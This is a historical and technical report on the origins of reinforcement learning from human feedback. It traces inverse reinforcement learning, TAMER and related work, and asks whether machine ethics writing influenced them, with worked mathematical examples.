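# The origins of preference learning in AI, and whether machine ethics contributed to them

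## The two research fields and how a debt between them can be tested

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their behaviour. Developers use it to turn language models into assistants, and it grew out of earlier machine learning work on agents that learn what people want. Machine ethics is a separate field, founded by philosophers and computer scientists, that studies how machines can take ethics into account in their decisions. Some of its founders wrote about machines that learn good behaviour through reward a decade before RLHF took its modern form. The people who built preference learning may have drawn on this work, or the two fields may have arrived at similar ideas separately.

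### Reinforcement learning and RLHF

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a program, by trial and error. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) describe the standard parts in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a review of research that joins the two fields. The agent starts in some state, takes an action, moves to the next state and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training searches for the policy that collects the most reward.

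Suppose a small robot stands in a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5, and starts on square 2. The squares are the states, and the actions are a step left and a step right. Square 1 pays a reward of 5, square 5 pays 10, the other squares pay nothing, and the run ends when the robot reaches either end. One step left earns 5 at once. Three steps right earn 10, but later. Reinforcement learning usually handles this trade-off by discounting: a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 shrinks a reward once for every step of delay, so that the agent maximises

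r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on. With γ = 0.9, the walk to the right is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, which beats 5, and the best policy from square 2 goes right. With γ = 0.5 the same walk is worth only 2.5, and the best policy goes left. Nobody tells the robot any of this. It tries both directions, keeps count of what it collects and shifts towards whatever has paid best.

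Someone had to choose the 5 and the 10, though, and outside a toy corridor that choice is often the hard part. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The programmer would have to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

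RLHF replaces the handwritten reward function with one learned from human judgments. People judge samples of the agent's behaviour, typically by picking the better of two. A program then fits a reward model to these judgments, a function that gives higher scores to the behaviour people preferred, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to score well on that model. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), RLHF differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in that people define the objective and keep refining it during training, rather than fixing it beforehand. The term is newer than the method. The survey traces it to papers from 2021 and 2022, while the 2017 paper used the word "preferences".

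### Machine ethics from the 1980s to *Moral Machines*

*Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) describes machine ethics as a field that "seeks to implement moral decision-making faculties in computers and robots". It distinguishes this field from computer ethics, which deals with what people do with their computers. One of its examples is a driverless train with five railway workers on one track ahead and a child on the other. Trains at the time did not take such facts into account, and machine ethicists asked whether engineers could and should change that. The field was also called machine morality, artificial morality and computational ethics.

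The phrase "machine ethics" is older than the field. The science writer M. Mitchell Waldrop used it in 1987 in "A Question of Responsibility", an article in the spring issue of AI Magazine. In 1991 James Gips, a computer scientist at Boston College, gave a workshop talk in Florida that became *Towards the Ethical Robot*, a chapter in the 1995 volume *Android Epistemology*. Gips began with Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics and asked how free-ranging robots ought to behave and what their top-level instructions should look like. The philosopher Peter Danielson published *Artificial Morality*, about "virtuous robots" that play games against one another in simulation, in 1992. Roger Clarke examined Asimov's laws in 1993 and 1994. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, summarises Clarke's reading: an engineer might well conclude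 from Asimov's stories that rules are a poor way to build a robot that must behave morally.

"Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent" (2000), by Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser, is the paper that later machine ethicists most often treat as a starting point. Allen came to the subject almost by accident. In an interview in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen (2010) recalled that a leading AI researcher had listed ethical machines among the topics where philosophers could help, just when an AI journal had invited Allen to contribute. Allen was a philosopher of science and mind who worked on animal cognition and had taken postgraduate computer science courses, specialising in AI. Allen said that he was "not an ethicist", but his colleague Varner was one. Their initial question was whether a machine could compute ethical theories such as Kant's or Bentham's.

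Wallach credits the 2000 paper with the term "artificial moral agents". The paper also proposed a moral Turing test, which Allen and colleagues later described. A judge reads pairs of descriptions of real actions, one by a person and one by a machine, with all identifying clues removed. The machine fails if the judge identifies it more often than chance. RLHF also has people compare pairs of behaviours, but in the proposal, as Allen and colleagues describe it, the judge's answers were used only to assess the machine, not to train it.

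A research community took shape around 2005. In 2004, the computer scientist Michael Anderson, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen presented "Towards Machine Ethics" at a workshop on agent organisations, part of the annual conference of AAAI, the main American scientific society for AI. The three then chaired an AAAI symposium on machine ethics in Arlington, Virginia, on 4–6 November 2005. (Vishwanath and colleagues refer to a 2006 workshop, but AAAI lists the symposium under 2005.) Also in 2005, Allen, Smit and Wallach's *Artificial Morality* discussed strategies for building artificial moral agents and how the criteria for success differ between them. *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published articles on machine ethics in July/August 2006, including "Why Machine Ethics?". *Moral machines* (Wallach and Allen, 2009) was the field's first book-length survey, and started from the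 premise that the software running autonomous systems was still "ethically blind".

### Top-down and bottom-up

Allen, Smit and Wallach's lasting contribution was to distinguish two ways of building a moral machine. A top-down designer picks an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, the golden rule or Asimov's laws, and programs it in. In Wallach's definition, the theory shapes the control architecture of the whole system. A bottom-up designer has the machine acquire moral competence through learning, development or simulated evolution. This designer states no theory at the outset, and any goal is closer to an ideal that has yet to be discovered.

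Allen compared top-down and bottom-up approaches in the 2010 interview. Top-down rules make the machine's commitments explicit and can be used to explain its decisions. But it is hard to write rules specific enough to apply unambiguously everywhere, and some rules require more information than any machine could gather and process. Bottom-up systems adapt and generalise from limited information, but it is often unclear why a complex one produced a particular outcome. Allen preferred a hybrid, in which a trained layer reacts quickly and a slower process checks the results against principles and retrains the layer when its reactions go wrong.

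The bottom-up approach sounds like RLHF. In a paper first submitted in May 2005, Wallach described designers who set up surroundings in which an agent can try out different actions, learn from them and be "rewarded for behavior that is morally praiseworthy". Wallach and Allen used nearly the same sentence in *Moral Machines*. With "behaviour that people prefer" in place of "behavior that is morally praiseworthy", it would be a fair one-line description of RLHF, written twelve years before the 2017 paper. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) make the connection explicit in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, which extends Wallach and Allen's framework into a continuum of methods. They place RLHF at the bottom-up end, together with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. But their continuum sorts methods by how they work,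 and two methods can work alike without either having come from the other.

The word "rewarded" is also weaker evidence of a link to reinforcement learning than it seems. In the sentences that follow it, Wallach discusses evolution as the model for bottom-up design, then game theory, Danielson's simulations, Aristotle on learning virtue through experience, and the child psychology of Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg. None of the twelve references in the 2005 article by Allen, Smit and Wallach is a work on reinforcement learning. They include Axelrod and Hamilton on the evolution of cooperation, E. O. Wilson's *Sociobiology* and Turing's 1950 paper. Allen and colleagues do list "learning algorithms", next to genetic algorithms, among bottom-up strategies in 2006. But Wallach (2007) remarked in another article that machine learning "has not been applied much to questions of moral development".

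At least one outsider noticed the gap at the time. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had a paper turned down for the 2005 symposium. In his published reply, *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, he complained that every paper on implementation relied on logic, apart from one by Marcello Guarini that trained a neural network. He argued that the meeting should at least have considered ethics at the level of the values that reinforce behaviour. Hibbard had a grievance, and "logic" is a loose description of a program by the Andersons and Armen that added up expected pleasures and displeasures. But none of the nineteen papers in the proceedings published by AAAI (2005) has "reinforcement learning" in its title, which is consistent with his complaint. Vishwanath and colleagues likewise date the growth of reinforcement learning within machine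 ethics to recent years.

More important for the question of debt, the bottom-up proposal left open who or what would reward praiseworthy behaviour. In the corridor example, someone chose the 5 and the 10. Wallach conceded that it was unclear what goal an evolving moral agent should have or how anyone could usefully define it, and elsewhere asked how one would describe the survival of the "most moral". RLHF addresses that kind of difficulty by fitting a model to people's judgments instead of trying to define the goal. This method is not specific to morality. Christiano and colleagues used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. So if RLHF owes anything to this early machine ethics writing, it is more likely an aim or a way of framing the problem than a mechanism, since the writing had not worked one out.

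### Which works count as ancestors

RLHF has many possible forerunners, and a reader who already suspects a link with machine ethics will tend to pick ones that fit. This report therefore uses the predecessors that Christiano and colleagues named in their 2017 paper, when nobody was asking about such a link. They mention inverse reinforcement learning as the option for tasks that a person can demonstrate. They discuss TAMER, in which a human trainer rewards an agent directly, and they say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work by Riad Akrour and colleagues, who had an expert rank a robot's behaviours. These three lines of research and the 2017 paper itself are the four cases.

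Kaufmann and colleagues, writing six years later, give a similar history. They trace modern RLHF to two groups that independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, one of them Akrour's, and they treat TAMER as part of an older tradition of learning directly from human rewards. Their survey leaves out pure inverse reinforcement learning because it learns from demonstrations rather than interactive feedback. It still belongs among the cases here because it is an early and much-cited method for learning a reward function from people when nobody can write one down.

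Choosing the cases this way can miss a real philosophical influence. Researchers list predecessors to show what is new in their own method, so they list methods that resemble it technically. This is one reason to look at more than references.

### What would count as evidence of a debt

A work has a direct debt to machine ethics if its authors used ideas from machine ethics themselves. It has an indirect debt if those ideas reached them through other writing, such as books on the risks of advanced AI. If similar ideas arose in both fields without passing from one to the other, this is parallel development.

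The reference list is the obvious place to start. A citation shows that the authors knew of a work, but not that they needed it, because authors also cite out of courtesy or at a reviewer's request. One therefore has to read the sentence containing the citation. A missing citation is weaker evidence, because conference papers are short and people rarely cite conversations. It means more when a paper has a natural place for the citation, such as a passage on human values, and cites someone else there. The 2017 paper has such a passage, on the misalignment between people's values and the objectives of AI systems.

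Authors also say why they want a method. If they write that they want robots to act morally, their work is at least close to machine ethics. Wanting to spare programmers the trouble of writing reward functions is a complete motive that doesn't involve machine ethics. But introductions are written partly to promote the work, and an author may have left out a second motive that seemed out of place in a technical paper.

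The origins of mathematics are harder to misrepresent because equations have a traceable history. The equation that Christiano and colleagues use to turn scores into predicted preferences goes back to a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Tracing a formula can settle where a mechanism came from, but it cannot show where an idea like "machines should learn their values from people" came from, because anyone can borrow that idea without an equation.

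Training, funding and shared venues show who could have met which ideas, but not whether those ideas influenced them. Allen, a philosopher with formal training in AI, still first approached machine morality by asking whether Kant's ethics is computable. He reported in 2010 that the US Navy and Army had both paid for research on ethical behaviour in robots, but a large agency funds many projects whose members never read one another's work. The 2005 machine ethics symposium was one of eight that AAAI ran in the same hotel over the same three days, so researchers from quite different areas could easily have talked without any record in the proceedings.

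Dates also matter, because an author cannot cite work that does not exist yet. The four cases differ a good deal in what machine ethics work existed when they appeared.

| Case | Machine ethics already available |
|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning (2000) | Waldrop, Gips, Danielson and Clarke; Allen, Varner and Zinser's paper came out the same year |
| TAMER (2009) | The above, the 2005 symposium and the 2005 and 2006 articles; *Moral Machines* was new |
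| Preference-based policy learning (2011) | All of the above |
| Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences (2017) | All of the above, and a larger later literature |

Early work on inverse reinforcement learning does not mention machine ethics, but this proves very little, because machine ethics hardly existed as a field at the time. By 2017 the same omission needs some explanation, even if it is only that the researchers did not know the literature or saw no use for it.

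These tests work best in combination. A direct debt is unlikely if a paper cites no machine ethics although plenty was in print, gives a practical motive, takes its mathematics from statistics and comes from authors with no visible tie to the field. It is still possible, because influence can also pass through conversation or the general culture. Gips and Wallach both open with Asimov, whom a reinforcement learning researcher could have read as a child. The idea of rewarding good behaviour is older still, and Wallach and Allen themselves offer childhood development as one model for the bottom-up approach. Two fields that draw on Asimov and on ordinary ideas about raising children will resemble each other even if their members never met, so resemblance alone cannot establish a debt. An acknowledgement, letter or interview in which one of the inventors names a machine ethicist would be much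 stronger evidence.

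## Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a reward function from behaviour

In the corridor example, someone chose the rewards and the robot found the best route. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a program instead observes an agent that already behaves well by some standard and works out which rewards would make that behaviour the best available. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posed the problem in 1998, two years before Allen, Varner and Zinser's paper on artificial moral agents.

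### What Russell and Ng wanted it for

Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), a three-page extended abstract for a conference on computational learning theory, is mostly about agents that observe only part of their surroundings and have to estimate the rest. That was also the subject of a 1997 invited talk, *Uncertain Learning Agents*. Russell came to the inverse problem, inferring a reward function from behaviour, by thinking about animals. If reinforcement learning is a good model of how animals and people learn, then they must be learning to maximise some reward, and nobody can observe that reward directly.

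Russell cites two examples of such an investigation in biology. Hoyt and Taylor (1981) measured how much energy horses use at different speeds, and found that within each gait a horse tends to choose the speed that takes the least energy per unit of distance. Farley and Taylor (1991) studied when horses switch from a trot to a gallop. Horses switched while trotting still took less energy, and they switched at lower speeds when they carried weights. The trigger seemed to be the force on their muscles and joints. In both studies, biologists observed how horses moved and tried to work out what the horses were minimising.

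Two years later Andrew Ng, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Russell published the first methods for solving the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They gave two uses for it. One was again scientific, and their example was foraging bees. Biologists had modelled bees as reinforcement learners whose reward depended on nectar. But a bee may also weigh nectar against flight distance, time, wind and predators, and a biologist cannot know beforehand how much each factor matters. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) still list bees and songbirds as the scientific case for IRL, and refer students to Ng and Russell's introduction.

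The other use was to teach machines. A designer with only a rough idea of the right reward function may still be able to observe an expert. Ng and Russell thought it better for the machine to learn the expert's reward function than to copy the expert's actions. They called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". For example, a driver has to brake differently on an icy road than on a dry one, but still wants to avoid pedestrians.

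### When a policy is optimal

Ng and Russell began with the easiest case, in which the program is given the agent's complete policy and how the world responds to every action. The only unknown is R, a list of the rewards for each state. P_π is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to every other under the observed policy, and P_a is the same table for an agent that takes action a instead.

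The value of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on. It equals the reward in that state plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next. For all states at once,

V = R + γP_πV, and therefore V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is below 1.

Now let the agent depart from its policy for one step, take action a, and then go back to the policy. The reward for the current state is the same either way, since in this version it depends only on the state. The agent gains or loses only through where it lands. Richard Bellman's work on dynamic programming in the 1950s supplies the rest of the proof: if no departure of a single step pays, no longer departure pays either. The policy is therefore optimal exactly when P_πV is at least as large as P_aV in every state. Putting in the formula for V gives Ng and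 Russell's condition:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

A corridor of three squares is enough to see what the condition allows. The robot can step left or right, a step into a wall leaves it where it is, and the run never ends. An observer sees that it always goes right, and then stays on square 3. With γ = 0.9, the values of the squares are

- V₁ = R₁ + 0.9R₂ + 8.1R₃
- V₂ = R₂ + 9R₃
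- V₃ = 10R₃

On square 1, going right leads to square 2 and going left leads back to square 1, so V₂ must be at least V₁. The other two squares work the same way, and the condition becomes

- square 1: 0.9R₃ + 0.1R₂ − R₁ ≥ 0
- square 2: 1.9R₃ − 0.9R₂ − R₁ ≥ 0
- square 3: R₃ − R₂ ≥ 0

A reward of 1 on square 3 and 0 elsewhere passes, with left-hand sides of 0.9, 1.9 and 1. A reward of 0 on every square also passes, because every route is then worth the same, which makes all three left-hand sides 0 and going right as good as any other choice. A reward of 7 on every square passes for the same reason. Behaviour rules out some reward functions, such as one with a reward only on square 1, but infinitely many remain. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy.

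### How the linear program chooses

To pick one, Ng and Russell looked for the reward function that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains, their method maximises the gap between the observed action and the next best one, summed over all states. Larger rewards would widen the gaps without limit, so the method caps the size of each reward. It also subtracts a penalty, a number λ (lambda) times the sum of the sizes of all the rewards, which favours reward functions that are zero in most states. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

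In the three-square corridor, the left-hand sides add up to 3.8R₃ − 1.8R₂ − 2R₁. If each reward must lie between −1 and 1, the answer depends on λ as follows.

| Penalty λ | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.8 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Between 1.8 and 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Between 2 and 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With λ at 3, the program returns what most people would guess, that the robot is trying to reach square 3. With λ at 4, it returns the useless all-zero reward. All four answers are consistent with what the robot did, and the choice among them comes from the designer's preference for clear and simple rewards. Ng and Russell acknowledged this, calling their criteria "natural heuristics".

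They also dealt with two harder cases. When there are too many states to list, the program describes each state by a few features, such as a car's speed, and looks for a weight for each feature. When it has only a sample of the agent's trajectories (the sequences of states and actions it passes through), the program repeatedly finds weights under which the agent does better than every policy generated so far, then trains a new policy on those weights and adds it to the set. They tested these methods on simple problems.

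### Matching an expert's features

Pieter Abbeel and Ng, by then at Stanford, turned this loop into a practical way to learn from a demonstrator in *Apprenticeship learning via inverse reinforcement learning* (2004). They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features,

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

where φ₁(s) might be 1 if the car is touching another car and 0 otherwise. The value of a policy is then the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, the discounted amount of each feature that it accumulates on average. Anyone can estimate the expert's feature expectations from recordings, without knowing the weights.

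Matching the expert's feature totals avoids the problem of degeneracy. A learner that does this performs about as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, even if the true weights remain unknown. Suppose that an expert driver accumulates 0.2 of the collision feature and 6.0 of the right-lane feature, and a learner accumulates 0.3 and 5.9. If no weight is larger than 1 in size, their total rewards can differ by at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm achieves a close match in a small number of rounds. Each round finds the weights that favour the expert over all earlier policies by the widest margin, then trains a new policy on them. The algorithm stops when no weights give the expert more than a tiny advantage.

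Their best-known experiment used a simple simulator of a three-lane motorway. The learner's car was faster than the traffic and could change lanes or drive on the verge. One of the authors demonstrated five styles of driving for about two minutes each. The algorithm learned both the "nice" style, in which the driver's first priority was to avoid collisions, and the "nasty" style, in which the driver hit as many cars as possible.

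In machine ethics, Allen, Smit and Wallach's bottom-up designer wanted a machine to acquire moral competence, which requires some view of which behaviour is good. Abbeel and Ng's method requires no such view, as they showed by teaching it to crash in a simulator. The same applies outside the simulator. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, the interviewer raises the case of a person with alcoholism. An IRL system that watched this person would infer that drinking is one of their goals, even though they may be trying to stop.

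The approach worked well as engineering. In the same interview, Christian attributes this to the fact that a driver's goals can be stated much more briefly than everything the driver does in traffic. Stanford researchers later used IRL on a physical model helicopter. Their system inferred the intended stunt from a human pilot's imperfect attempts, and could then fly it better than the pilot.

### Maximum entropy and imperfect experts

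Feature matching is ambiguous because many policies, and mixtures of policies, can match the same features. It also does not account for an expert who sometimes makes mistakes. Ng and Russell had already named imperfect behaviour as an important open problem. Brian Ziebart and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University addressed both problems in "Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2008).

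Their starting point was a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes had put forward in 1957. Among all probability distributions that fit what one knows, choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread out and so adds no further assumptions. Ziebart and colleagues applied it to trajectories. If the average features have to match the expert's and the outcome of each action is certain, the most spread-out distribution is

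P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where R(τ) is the total reward along trajectory τ, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a trajectory thus grows exponentially with its reward. If three routes home have total rewards of 3, 2 and 0, the model predicts that the driver will take them about 71%, 26% and 4% of the time. Good routes are common and bad ones are rare, but none is impossible.

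Learning then means finding the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. A program can do this through repeated small corrections, raising a feature's weight if the expert shows more of that feature than the model predicts and lowering it if the expert shows less. The corrections stop when the model's predicted features match the expert's, as Abbeel and Ng required.

A reward of zero everywhere no longer fits the driver's behaviour well, because it would make the three routes equally likely, and the driver takes the first one seven times out of ten. Some ambiguity remains, since adding the same amount to all three rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged.

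Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS recordings of drivers in a road network with hundreds of thousands of states. Using about twenty features of the roads, their program learned which routes drivers preferred and could predict a driver's destination from the first part of a trip. Ziebart later developed maximum causal entropy IRL, a version for worlds in which actions have uncertain results. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular form of IRL at the time.

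When there are only two trajectories, Ziebart's formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model in the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. They did not necessarily take it from IRL, since researchers in several fields, including economics, had arrived at the same exponential rule.

### The reference lists

Russell's three-page 1998 abstract has 23 references. Fourteen are on reinforcement learning, control under uncertainty and probabilistic models, the main subjects of the talk. Six are on animals or models of animal learning: the two horse papers, one paper each on bees and birdsong, a neural network model of escape, avoidance and imitation, and "Operant Conditioning in Skinnerbots" by David Touretzky and Lisa Saksida. Touretzky and Saksida applied to robots the methods that the psychologist B. F. Skinner and his followers had used to train animals with rewards.

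The remaining three are from economics and decision analysis. In a 1978 paper, Thomas Sargent used data on employment and wages to estimate how firms decide how many workers to employ when changing that number is costly. John Rust's "Do People Behave According to Bellman's Principle of Optimality?" was an unpublished manuscript from 1994. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) is a handbook on how to find out, by asking, what trade-offs a person is willing to make.

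Rust had already done something very close to IRL. In a 1987 study, he examined the records of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison and decided when to replace each bus's engine. Replacing an engine too early wastes money, and replacing it too late risks a breakdown. Rust assumed that Zurcher was weighing these costs sensibly over time, and calculated which costs would best explain his decisions. Economists call this structural estimation. They usually assume that each choice also has a random advantage or drawback that the decision-maker can see but the economist cannot. Under the standard assumption about how these advantages and drawbacks vary, the probability of each choice is again exponential in its value.

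Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues write in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* that machine learning and economics developed their methods for this problem independently. They contrast the entropy principle behind Ziebart's method with the economists' use of unobserved random factors. Russell's reference list includes both Sargent and Rust, so he knew that economists had studied the question, but Ng and Russell's linear program is different from Rust's method. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes a looser connection to revealed preference, the idea in economics and psychology that people's choices show what they want. Research on revealed preference typically looks at single decisions, and IRL at long sequences of them.

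The 2000 paper's introduction draws on the same research on bees and songbirds. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper has 14 references, none of them about animals or ethics. Six are about machines that learn from demonstrations, including Dean Pomerleau's 1989 work on a self-driving vehicle, and two are about how people move their arms. Others cover the mathematics: Alan Manne's 1960 article on linear programming for sequences of decisions, a textbook on convex analysis, and Vladimir Vapnik's *Statistical Learning Theory*. Abbeel and Ng cite Vapnik for support vector machines, which separate two groups of data points by the widest possible margin, much as they separated the expert from the other policies.

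### Kalman's inverse problem

Russell's list omits the closest mathematical forerunner, the control engineer Rudolf Kalman's 1964 paper "When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?", published in the *Journal of Basic Engineering*. Engineers normally decide how heavily to penalise errors and control effort, then calculate the best controller. Kalman started with a controller and asked which penalties, if any, would make it optimal.

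The simplest case has one variable. Let x be a machine's distance from its target. Without control the error grows at the rate ax, and the controller pushes back with a force u = −kx. The engineer wants to keep down the total over time of qx² + u², where q sets how much error matters compared with effort. Solving this problem backwards, from k to q, gives

q = k² − 2ak.

With a = 1, a controller with k = 3 has q = 3, so it is optimal for an engineer who minds error three times as much as effort. A controller with k = 1.5 also brings the machine back to its target, but its q is −0.75. That would mean the engineer likes error, so no reasonable cost function of this kind makes the controller optimal. Kalman worked out the general condition for linear systems with a single control. His version also avoids the zero-reward problem, because the weight on effort is fixed in advance and only the weight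 on error is unknown.

Later researchers put Kalman into the history of IRL. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) cites him with Sargent, Russell, and Ng and Russell, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites him with Rust. These citations show that the problem is older than its current name, but they aren't evidence that Russell got it from Kalman. Russell knew control theory and may have met the inverse problem there, or he may have arrived at it by thinking about how horses and bees behave.

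### Could Russell have drawn on machine ethics?

Russell cited none of the few machine ethics works in print by 1998. Such an omission means very little in most short abstracts, but it means somewhat more here because Russell cited other fields freely. In three pages he cited an unpublished economics manuscript and two papers on horses, so he probably had room to cite a machine ethics work if one had seemed relevant.

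The IRL papers had no obvious reason to cite machine ethics. Gips asked what a robot's top-level instructions should be, while Russell asked how to infer a goal from behaviour, which biologists and economists had already studied with real data. The work in Russell's reference list that comes closest to being about values is Keeney and Raiffa's handbook, which helps people make decisions by their own preferences without judging whether those preferences are moral. The mathematics of IRL also has clear sources in dynamic programming, linear programming, support vector machines and statistical physics.

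Ziebart and colleagues took their technical problem from Abbeel and Ng, and their application was predicting where drivers would go. They could still have come across machine ethics, which was better established by the time of their paper, through AAAI. It hosted the 2005 machine ethics symposium and ran the 2008 conference where they presented their work.

Russell's own recollections point the same way, though he was thinking about the dangers of AI before he thought of IRL. He and Peter Norvig included a section on what would happen if the field succeeded in the first edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell dates this to 1994 and describes the section as equivocal, since it said that people might lose control or there might be a golden age. IRL could therefore have begun as an answer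 to his worry about those dangers.

In *Defining Intelligence*, an interview for the website Edge, Russell (2017) recalled a youth full of science fiction, including *2001* and *Star Trek*, but described himself at that age as "a pretty straightforward techno-optimist" who had given little thought to controlling AI. He credited philosophy with helping his early research on a different idea, redefining rationality for machines with limited time and memory. Reading philosophers had taught him to step back from a paradox and question its assumptions, but he did not connect this lesson with ethics.

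Russell said in the podcast that around 2013 he came to think AI researchers had set up their whole field wrongly, by building machines that pursue whatever fixed objective people give them. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) places the decisive moment in 2014, when Russell was on the Paris metro on his way to a choir rehearsal. It struck him that the purpose of AI was to improve the overall quality of human experience, but he did not yet see how a machine could know what that was. A few months later he talked about IRL with Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes on the risks of advanced AI, at a meeting in the German foreign ministry. "That was where the two things came together," Russell told the magazine.

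The magazine does not report what gave Russell the idea in 1998, and people can misremember their own motives. But by 2020 Russell was one of the best-known advocates of AI that learns human preferences, so it would have suited him to say that he had invented IRL for that purpose. Instead, he dated the connection to sixteen years later.

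## TAMER and other agents trained by human reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs someone who can do the task well, but many people can judge a task they can't do themselves. Someone who cannot fly a helicopter can still see that it is wobbling. From about 2000, several groups built agents that learn from such judgments, which people give as reward and punishment while the agent acts. The best known is TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed at the University of Texas at Austin. TAMER is closer than IRL to Wallach's bottom-up approach, in which an agent would be rewarded for praiseworthy behaviour, because a person gives the rewards directly.

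### Cobot, virtual dogs and a kitchen

*Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes a program of the same name that Stone helped build. Cobot was a character in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where users move between rooms, chat and type verbs to act things out. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as proposing a topic, introducing two users to each other or keeping quiet. Users could then type "reward" or "punish". A hug also counted as weak praise, and a spank as weak punishment. Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions.

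Because many users shared one room, Isbell and colleagues had to decide whose approval counted. They had Cobot learn each user's preferences separately and then combine the policies for the users present, so that a few keen trainers could not dictate its behaviour to everyone else. They treated this as a design decision, where a machine ethicist might have seen a question of fairness, and gave faster learning as another reason for it. They also found that Cobot's average reward fell over time, even though it had learned what its most dedicated users liked. Some users got bored with its tricks, and satisfied users tended to stop giving feedback.

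Other researchers borrowed methods from animal trainers. In clicker training, a trainer first teaches an animal to associate a click with a reward, and then uses the click as the reward. Frédéric Kaplan and colleagues tried this on a robot dog in 2002. *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters* (Blumberg and colleagues, 2002) presented an animated dog that combined reinforcement learning with insights from animal training. The dog could learn sequences of actions and link them to spoken cues.

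*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), from the MIT Media Lab, examined whether people give rewards the way learning algorithms assume. Eighteen participants taught Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to bake a cake. They could send rewards between −1 and 1 and attach them to particular objects. Seventeen participants succeeded, but the group did not use the rewards as intended. Fifteen rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. This made no sense as feedback on what Sophie had done, so they were presumably telling her what to pick up next. On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive, and most participants gave mainly positive rewards from the start, when Sophie was still doing badly. In interviews, several said they thought she would learn better from encouragement.

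### How TAMER learns from a key press

Cobot and Sophie treated human feedback as ordinary reward and tried to collect as much of it as possible over time. TAMER instead fits a model that predicts the feedback. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) introduced the method for slow tasks, and *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) extended it to fast ones. The agent repeats the following steps.

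1. It checks whether the trainer has pressed a key since the last step. One key means good and another bad, and several presses make a stronger signal.
2. If so, it compares the signal with what its model predicted for the action in question, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. If not, it leaves the model alone, because the trainer may be satisfied or may have stopped watching.
3. It predicts how much reward the trainer would give for each action now available.
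4. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

Supervised learning fits a model to examples that a person has labelled, such as photographs marked as cats or dogs. In TAMER, the examples are the agent's actions, and each key press is a label.

In Knox and Stone's first application, the game of Tetris, the model described the board with 22 features, such as the height of each column and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). It predicted the trainer's signal as a weighted sum of the changes that a move makes to these features. After each signal the program updates every weight by the rule

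wᵢ ← wᵢ + α(h − ĥ)Δfᵢ

where h is the trainer's signal, ĥ is the model's prediction, Δfᵢ is the change in feature i, and α (alpha) is a small step size.

For example, a simplified player has two features, the number of holes and the height of the tallest column. Both weights start at 0, and α is 0.1. The player drops a piece that creates two holes and raises the tallest column by one row. The model predicts 0, but the trainer presses the key for bad, which counts as −1, so the error is −1. The weight on holes becomes 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2, and the weight on height becomes 0.1 × (−1) × 1 = −0.1.

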